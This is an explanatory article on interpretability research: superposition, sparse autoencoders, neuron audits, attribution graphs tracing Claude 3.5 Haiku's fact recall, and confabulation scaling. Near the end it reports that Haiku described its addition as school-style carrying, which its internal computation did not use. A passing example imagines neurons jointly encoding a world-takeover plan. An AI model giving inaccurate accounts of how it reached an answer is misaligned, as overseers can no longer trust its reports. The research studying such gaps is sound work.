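When two features are present, the output can be badly wrong. The arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to a short vector that points towards feature 2, so the output is 0.45 for feature 2 and zero for the two features that are present. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of the same error, in which "dog" and "heart" together come out as "apple".

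Whether the pentagon is worth using depends on how often such collisions happen. The table compares the pentagon with storing two features perfectly and always guessing the average for the other three. To keep the arithmetic simple, every feature is either fully on or fully off, and all five matter equally.

| Chance that each feature is on | Average squared error, two features stored | Average squared error, pentagon |
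|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.030 | 0.0013 |

For common features the pentagon is twice as bad as the alternative, but for rare ones it is more than twenty times better. Most of the things a language model has to represent are rare, since few sentences concern Peru or knot theory. Overlap also does no harm if two features never occur together, so unrelated features can overlap with the least harm. Cat faces and car fronts seldom share a patch of a photograph, so 4e:55 looked like a clear example of this kind of overlap.

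The toy model shows that superposition can be useful and that ordinary training can produce it. But by design, the model has five known features and only two dimensions to represent them. Nobody knows InceptionV1's features in advance, so the toy model can't establish that any particular neuron in InceptionV1 is an example of superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do store features on top of one another, researchers need a way to separate them again. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that they train on the activations of the network they want to study. It takes an activation vector x, computes a long list f of feature strengths, and tries to rebuild x from them:

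f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The list f is usually at least several times as long as x. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a dictionary. In the loss, the squared difference penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the sum of strengths penalises using many features at once. Training therefore favours rebuilding each activation accurately from a few dictionary entries. Researchers choose λ to set how much accuracy they will give up to use fewer features. They also fix the length of every column at one, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the second penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long.

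The penalty distorts the result. If a single feature is present with true strength a and the autoencoder assigns it strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest when f = a − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates every strength and drops features weaker than λ/2. The penalty also favors merging features that occur together. If two perpendicular features always appear together, each with strength 1, listing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single entry pointing halfway between them incurs only √2 λ. The autoencoder will tend to merge them even if later layers use them separately. A low loss shows that the dictionary describes the activations compactly, but the network may compute with different units.

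In the early results, features were nonetheless much easier to interpret than neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic broke down a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons into about 4,000 features. A human rater scored samples of neurons and features for interpretability from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

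A year later Anthropic did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. These included features for immunology, coding errors, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). Anthropic added the bridge feature's vector to the model's internal representation of every word, producing a version that kept bringing up the bridge. The public could talk to it for a day. The intervention showed that later layers respond to the vector, but not that Claude has exactly one bridge feature or that the autoencoder had drawn the feature's boundary correctly.

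*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the network that had started the argument. The autoencoders were trained on five of its early layers, with two to eight times as many dictionary entries as the layer had neurons. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at particular angles, with gaps between the angles, and the autoencoders found detectors for angles in those gaps. Superposition could explain this, since the network might store the missing detectors across several neurons. But a curve at an in-between angle would also partly excite the neurons on both sides of the gap, and an autoencoder could give that combination its own entry.

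### Good scores on untrained networks

As a control experiment, researchers in 2025 trained autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random, so the transformers had learned nothing. By common measures, these autoencoders did about as well as those for trained networks, which damaged confidence in the measures.

A random transformer can produce this result because it still gives different tokens, such as "Peru" and "llama", different random vectors, and layers with random weights preserve much of that difference. An autoencoder can then find an entry that fires on "Peru" and that is easy to label. The researchers offered two possible explanations. Text may already consist of sparse, overlapping properties that random layers pass on, or the random layers may create some of the overlap themselves. The researchers accept that some features in trained models come from learned computation,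 but they object that an average score over a whole dictionary often can't show whether the dictionary contains such features.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes other problems that had already lowered expectations in 2024 and 2025. Different teams analyzed the same model and found different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might also fire on vaguely awe-inspiring text, or on text with no visible connection to religion. Simpler methods generally did as well as the features, or better, at practical work such as lie detection. Olah had warned that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a remark quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

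Researchers still use sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia, an online library of interpretability tools, lists autoencoders for recent open models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Close relatives of the sparse autoencoder supply the features in attribution graphs, which trace how a model handles a single prompt. But few people now expect one kind of dictionary to describe everything. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will use different tools for different parts of a model. He favours methods that look for small groups of directions, rather than single ones, in the residual stream. He considers MLP layers already fairly sparse and tractable.

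### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata goes further than Balsam and argues that most neurons never needed untangling. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning spreads during training by small steps, each to something related. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the letters "iy" and the phrase would call the neuron polysemantic.

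In another case, which thezvi quotes, a neuron in a frontier model fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that hides the original letters. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both also involved "pr".

If superposition is correct and a shortage of neurons forces unrelated things together, a smaller network should have more neurons like the supposed cat-and-car mixture. Under recursive generalisation, neurons group similar things, so a smaller network should have broader categories. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and reports broader categories in the smaller ones. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions have several neurons for specific cars.

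Cammarata also blames InceptionV1's original design for much of the difficulty in interpreting its neurons. When researchers first studied the network, they could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. He now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Since the network's size didn't change, a shortage of neurons can't have caused the earlier difficulty. If other people reproduced this result with their own raters, it would be the essay's strongest evidence against the superposition account of InceptionV1.

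The weak point of recursive generalisation is the word "related", because people are good at finding links between any two things, including cats and cars. A proposed link is much more convincing if it predicts responses to new inputs, as the V shape does for pool tables. It would also help to know how often observers find a "main job" in a random combination of neurons, which should not have one.

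### What the audit counted

Cammarata and his colleagues also did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. They estimate that about 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. They don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. In most recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream. One of them, the gate, first passes through a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The other can have either sign. If the gate is 3 and the other number is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the MLP layer subtracts the neuron's output vector from the residual stream rather than adding it. The audit treats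 the two ends separately because inputs that drive the neuron strongly negative can be quite different from those that drive it strongly positive. A neuron with unrelated roles at its two ends would count as two clean poles, though someone counting whole neurons might call it polysemantic.

The figures also depend on how many weak activations one includes. The model has a neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and whether it represents one thing or several is a matter of judgement. Cammarata says that when he examined small samples more closely, looking only at strong activations, closer to 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any single figure as precise.

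As thezvi points out, it is misleading to compare the 90 per cent, as news reports did, with a 2023 result from a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, which found about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. GPT-2 XL is an older and much smaller model, and its neurons have hardly any negative range, so the 2023 team counted neurons rather than poles. The team also used a different test. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and a model then predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone. A neuron counted as interpretable only if the predictions were good, so it could fail because it mixed several things or because GPT-4 had described it badly.

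A better comparison keeps the model the same. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata used modern AI tools to look again at a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. The network had not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different criterion. The sample fixes the figure to within about four percentage points, but it doesn't show how much of the rise is due to the tools and how much to a more generous idea of "one main meaning".

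### Tests of neurons as units

On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Cammarata. The researchers studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results support the general claim but don't confirm the audit's percentages. They concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", but found that most have a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest.

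They first checked how many activations the model needs by setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in its expert layers to zero each time it ran. Its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so most of a neuron's influence comes from its rare strong activations, which are also the ones that people find easiest to describe. A particular skill, such as multi-step reasoning, could still be damaged without much change in the average loss.

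Next, AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and a rough description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. A harder test was to switch a neuron off, which makes the original model's predictions worse, and then replace its strong activations with values guessed from the description. The guesses repaired 73 per cent of the most that such a replacement could repair. Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write texts that excited neurons more than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Descriptions that were only made to fit a few examples after the fact would be unlikely to work so well on new text.

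Researchers outside Goodfire had been moving in the same direction. In January 2026, nine months before the essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that describing a computation in terms of MLP neurons can be as sparse as describing it in terms of autoencoder features. On one task, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behavior. Getting a shorter list of parts had been one of the main practical reasons for training an autoencoder, and this finding removes it.

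*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggests that earlier researchers should have looked at a neuron's effect on the output instead of the inputs that activate it. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about one of the Gospels. It looks as polysemantic as 4e:55 if judged by those inputs. But in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automatic description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, had not mentioned John.

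Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This may be partly because a neuron can fire for all sorts of inputs but always writes along the same line in the residual stream, in one direction or the other. They also tested the objection that models spread each fact over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

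### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Neel Nanda, who studied the modular addition network and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's own examples still look polysemantic. Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, he considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes none of the underlying problems easier. Both men commented on the essay before the companion paper came out. The tests in that paper partly address Nanda's objection that the definition is too loose, since a model could not fill in a neuron's missing activations from a vague description.

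Opinions of the essay split roughly by profession. Some OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability called it a historic moment, while interpretability researchers, including OpenAI's Leo Gao, said it was merely fine, according to a post that thezvi quotes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, replied with a sceptical parable. thezvi got the impression that the work slightly lowered Yudkowsky's estimate of that danger. Cammarata wrote a follow-up after the online discussion. The essay labels as highly speculative its boldest suggestion, that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs.

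Nanda's other objection, that neurons might do something different in combination, would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. In a far-fetched example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, *Media Monitor* reports. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but his view is compatible with 90 per cent of poles having one main job, because a list of parts doesn't explain how they work together.

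Readable neurons would not eliminate superposition either. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and each of the model's 307,200 neurons writes to it along its own direction. If even one neuron in a hundred had a distinct meaning, there would be 3,072 meanings, but at most 1,600 of their directions could be mutually perpendicular. The rest would have to overlap, causing interference that later layers have to handle. Cammarata's evidence concerns whether single neurons mix unrelated things. There are no neurons to label between the layers, where attention heads carry information from one position to another. In HeadTopics' account, Nanda insists that researchers have to follow how the neurons connect to explain even one answer.

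## A factual question traced through a large model

Researchers at Anthropic have traced such connections for single prompts given to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model continues with "Austin". Most people would reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model could take the same steps within the arithmetic for a single token, without writing "Texas", or it could have memorised the ending from similar sentences in its training text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both.

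### Making an attribution graph

They traced the answer with an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt in which most nodes are features and the arrows show how much each feature contributed to other features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

The method begins with a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. "Cross-layer" means that a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one:

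aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁,ₖa₁ + D₂,ₖa₂ + … + Dₖ,ₖaₖ

Here xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, aₖ is the list of feature strengths at that layer, and ŷₖ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets numbers below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training sets the matrices E and D and penalises the use of many features, as with a sparse autoencoder. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. Ameisen and colleagues note that the remaining steps also work with ordinary MLP neurons.

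The substitute is only a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on a smaller, 18-layer model by replacing all the MLP layers at once. They used prompts that the original model answered correctly, but without giving the answer a very high probability. The substitute's most probable next token matched the original's in half of the cases.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore run the real model, record the difference between each MLP output and its predicted value, and add that difference back as a fixed vector, called an error term. They also freeze the attention weights at their values from that run. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls the corrected version a local replacement model. Its output on that prompt matches the real model's exactly, but only because the researchers have added whatever was missing. Nobody can interpret the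 error terms, and the graph does not show where they come from.

With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. Each contribution is the strength of the earlier feature multiplied by a fixed connection. The table gives invented numbers for a feature that makes the model more likely to say "Austin":

| Source | Strength | Connection | Contribution |
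|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error terms | | | −0.3 |

The total is 3.4. If the feature's threshold is 2.5, it is active with strength 3.4. Without "Texas" the total would be 1.4, and without "say a capital" it would be 2.2, so either way the feature would stay at zero. A sum followed by a threshold can make an answer depend on two things jointly, which the one-layer attention model in the Peru example could hardly do.

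About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. This still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The researchers read examples of text that activate each feature, label the features, and group similar ones by hand. The simplified diagrams in their papers show these groups.

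Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the attention heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the name of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and the "N" of its acronym, which the model completed correctly. The graph traced the "D", "A" and "G" to the three words they came from, while "National" seemed to have almost no effect. They suspect that it mainly influenced which positions the heads attended to.

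### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", because it raises the probability of capital city names in general. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin". Another path leads to "Austin" without going through "Texas".

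All this describes the substitute, so the researchers then intervened in the real model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", the "say a capital" features weakened and "Texas" hardly changed. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

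Lindsey and colleagues then replaced Texas with California inside the model. They took the California features from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones switched on, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt had not changed, so later parts of the model must have used the inserted features to work out which capital to name. The swap also worked with other places, but the features for places that were not US states sometimes had to be switched on more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit the circuit less naturally.

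The swap is good evidence that the model has a "Texas" step and can use it. It doesn't show how much of the ordinary answer comes from that step and how much from the shortcut. The transcoder may also make the shortcut look more important than it is. Its features can write directly to distant layers, and the penalty favors using few of them, so it can represent a chain of several steps as a single jump. That bias could hide an intermediate step but is less likely to produce a false one.

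Some of the agreement between graph and model is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues held the changed features in place up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the effects on other features had to match the arrows in the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento". They also settled on their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust their explanation afterwards.

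The same method revealed an intermediate step in Haiku's answer to a medical question. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which one other symptom to check. Haiku answered "visual disturbances". Its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku chose decreased appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that the graph showed as the other candidates. The result was much less clear for a similar prompt about a breathless man with swollen ankles. Haiku sensibly chose chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had compared diagnoses.

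Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples, which they call a biased sample, from these successes. Even in these cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The examples show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not that the model usually answers questions this way. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since worked together to replicate and extend the method.

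### How a model recalls a fact

An arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" leaves open where in the weights the model stores the connection. Kevin Meng and colleagues tackled this kind of question in 2022 with causal tracing, a method that Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, describe and reuse. The researchers first run the model on a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and save its activations. Next they add random noise to the embeddings of "Angela Merkel", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation, and measure how far the probability of "German" recovers:

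indirect effect = P(answer, with one activation restored) − P(answer, with noise only)

If the noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, that activation has an indirect effect of 0.4. In the GPT models that Meng and colleagues studied, the MLP layers had notably large indirect effects at the last token of the subject, which in this example is the last piece of "Merkel".

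In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues traced the remaining steps by blocking attention between chosen positions and checking when this made the correct answer less likely. In their account, the early and middle layers gather attributes of the subject at its last token, so the vector at "Merkel" comes to hold "German" along with other attributes of hers. Information about the requested attribute, her mother tongue, moves to the final position. Later attention heads then use it to pick out the matching attribute.

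Researchers can correct a false belief in a model by changing the weights in particular layers. This picture suggested that the best layers to change would be the ones that hold the fact, but Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the best layers are often not the ones that causal tracing identifies. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored where the researcher made the change.

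The location also varies between models. Choe and colleagues tested 17 of them and found that early MLP layers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers mattered most in Qwen and DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is a distilled version built on Qwen, so the attention result may apply to only one family. Restoring early attention outputs in the Qwen models helped a great deal, but cutting them off in a second test did little harm. They decided that the second test was too weak, and a stronger one that set the outputs to zero agreed with the first. Another possible explanation for the second test's result is that the models have a backup for those outputs.

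### Redundant paths

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked directly for backups. They took 2,000 prompts that LLaMA 3.1 8B answered correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B answered correctly, and asked which layers must process the subject for the model to give the right answer.

They first found the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the subject. They copied the vector at "Merkel" from one layer into all later layers and looked for the earliest layer from which the copied vector still led to the answer "German". On average this was about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

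Then they tested which earlier layers were necessary for the answer. They ran the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and saved the activations. In the Merkel run, they passed the vector at "Merkel" directly from one chosen layer to a later one and used the Gates activations in the layers between. If a skipped layer had mattered, the answer would have changed, perhaps to "English". In their illustration, passing the vector from the initial embedding directly to layer 4 preserves the answer, but passing it directly to layer 5 does not. They made the longest skip that worked each time, which left a short path from which they could remove no further layer.

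| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Most paths needed several layers, so no single layer held a typical fact. The "non-contiguous" in the title fits Qwen better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the main paths skip no layers. The evidence for redundancy is strong in both models. The alternative paths are longer than the main ones and end much deeper in the network, at layer 14 on average in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. The search tried only a small part of the possible combinations of layers, so there may be more alternative paths. However, the researchers found these paths by forcing the model to use them, and they don't know whether the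 model ever uses them on its own.

They also found that the "gather attributes" and "extract one" stages are not always separate. In LLaMA, when every earlier layer contained information about someone else, the finished vector at the subject ("Merkel" in this example) was enough to produce the answer in 55.5 per cent of cases. In the other cases, later positions also needed information from the subject's earlier vectors.

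Hochman and colleagues propose that this explains the mismatch Hase found. If the model has to transform the subject's vector several times, a change at any necessary step can alter the answer, wherever the model stores the fact. They did not edit any facts to test the idea, but it fits their results.

Given these results, the single arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" in the Dallas graph may represent computation in several layers. The graph was also made from one ordinary run, so it cannot show backup paths that were inactive in that run.

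### Facts that depend on the date

Unlike Merkel's mother tongue, the correct answers to many questions change over time. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how four models with 7 to 8 billion weights choose between such answers, using prompts of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for".

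Niwa and colleagues found two routes from the year to the answer. In the first, information about the year reaches the tokens of Ronaldo's name in the early and middle layers, so the vector at his name already makes the club for that year more likely. They tested this by moving the vector from a prompt with one year into the same prompt with another. If the vector came from the 2020 prompt, for instance, the score for Juventus would rise and the score for Real Madrid would fall. The scores for answers from other years hardly changed. A general "2020" signal, estimated from prompts about other people, produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the person.

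On the other route, the final position in the prompt receives information about the year directly, from the middle layers onwards. This signal doesn't favour any club at first. When Niwa and colleagues inserted it into a prompt with a different year, it closed 37 to 49 per cent of the gap between the two answers. It closed at most 1 per cent when they also stopped the MLP layers at the final position from responding to it. Those layers, mainly the upper ones, turn the information about the year into a signal that favours a particular club.

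To see how the routes combine, the researchers let each model use both, either one alone, or neither. The routes' separate effects added up to nearly their combined effect, within 5 per cent in three models and 7 per cent in the fourth. Each route helped on its own in about three quarters of cases or more. For questions about political offices, 64 to 75 per cent of the effect came through the person's name, compared with 20 to 46 per cent for questions about sports teams.

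These models therefore don't look up one finished answer at one place. But the word order in the prompts helped make the first route possible, because a token can draw only on earlier tokens. If the year came after Ronaldo's name, the vector at his name could not contain the year. The study also covers only English prompts and only facts the models already got right.

### Recalling features

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that recalling facts is one case of a more general process in which networks recall features. People usually describe a network as combining simple features into complex ones, such as edges into a circle. Beckmann points out that the same multiplication by a weight matrix can also be read as recall. Each input feature has its own row of weights, which the network multiplies by the feature's strength and adds to the output. An active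 "Michael Jordan" feature then brings in "basketball" and "Chicago Bulls", although neither was in the input. A network that reads handwritten digits might use a "circle" feature to bring in 0, 6, 8 and 9. The recalled association can also be true by definition, as when "bachelor" brings in "unmarried", or it can be false.

Because both readings describe the same arithmetic, Beckmann suggests telling them apart by dividing the largest incoming weight of an output feature by the sum of all its incoming weights, using absolute values. A ratio near 1 suggests recall, because one input accounts for nearly all the incoming weight, while a ratio near 0 suggests combination, because the weight is spread across many inputs.

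Nobody has yet tested this on a trained model, and the Dallas example shows a difficulty. In the invented table above, the connections to "say Austin" are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the ratio is 0.5. The "say Austin" feature combines "Texas" with "say a capital", but the same step also retrieves the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. A fact that links two things to a third may always fall between Beckmann's categories.

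### Declining and inventing

A model also has to produce something when it has no fact to recall. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an unfamiliar name, and it continued with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable output for a system trained to predict text, since the next word is almost certainly a sport. When they put the same thing to the model as a user's question, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could not find a record of him, because later training had changed how it responds in conversations.

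The attribution graph for the apology suggests that the model declines by default. Features that respond to conversations in general activate a group of features labelled "can't answer". Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. When the name is Michael Jordan, features labelled "known answer" and "known entity" suppress both groups, so the model can answer "Basketball". Javier Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names.

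The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline to answer the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal strengths. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

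The account explains one natural error. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers doing the study, it answered that it could not confidently name one. In the Karpathy case, several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Karpathy's name seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the default, although Haiku could not recall a paper of his. Familiar names usually go with known facts, so the error should be most likely for obscure questions about well-known people.

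### A law of recall

Some of this is predictable without looking inside a model. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked the title, authors, year and other details against databases, and a language model judged whether each reference was relevant. The researchers combined the results into a quality score between 0 and 1. For 16 models whose sizes were public, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, they fitted this formula:

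quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the catalogue OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives these scores for the most and least common topics in the study:

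| Model size | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) | Climate change (about 1,200,000 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

Making a model ten times larger improves its score as much as making the topic about 1,600 times more common. The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in scores across the 384 combinations of model and topic (R² = 0.599), and size alone accounts for 42 per cent. Much of the remainder comes from differences between models of the same size, whose scores can differ by up to 0.23.

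Smith and colleagues explain the shape of the curve by superposition. In their account, overlapping facts interfere less in a larger model, and facts that appear often in training leave a stronger signal, so the rarest facts are the first to be lost in the noise. They say that this account inspired the formula and that other accounts might fit the same curve. The models' recall is at least consistent with their account. The papers that LLaMA 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version, which could recall less famous work. The smallest models fell back on templates. One with a billion weights gave nine references in political science, and eight of them were the same book with different years.

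The law is a correlation and has been tested only on scholarly references in English. Nobody outside the companies knows how often each topic appears in their training data. Matthew Smith, the lead author, co-founded the service that checked the references. His co-authors compared the service's results with human judgements without his involvement. In that comparison, the service never accepted an invented reference, but it failed to confirm some real ones.

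Smith and colleagues also use the law to predict that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to score 0.90 on the rural topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations to a model at least eighty times larger than any in the fit, so it is safer to conclude that giving the model a search tool would be cheaper.

The scores are little help in predicting when a model will decline to answer. The prompt called for ten references and no commentary, so the models had almost no way to say they didn't know. Smith and colleagues recorded one refusal in 912 combinations of model and topic, from GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration.

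## How language models add numbers and count characters

A model has to store a fact such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue, but it can either store the answer to a sum or work it out. A large model could memorise all 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers below 100. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 along two paths at once.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

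This split lets the model get an exact answer from a rough estimate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by up to four and still give the right answer. Here it is off by three. If the estimate had been 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85.

The model has memorised, as most people have, that adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. It uses the same feature in texts that contain no written sum. One is a table of astronomical observations. An observation began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that this one ended at minute 45. Another is a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model gave the year as 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model gave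 1998. They don't know how the model recognises that such texts call for addition.

### The model's account of its own method

When asked how it got 95, Haiku answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the "95" in that conversation and found the same estimate and last-digit features as before. The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 with the 9. But carrying, the method people learn at school, did not appear in the graph.

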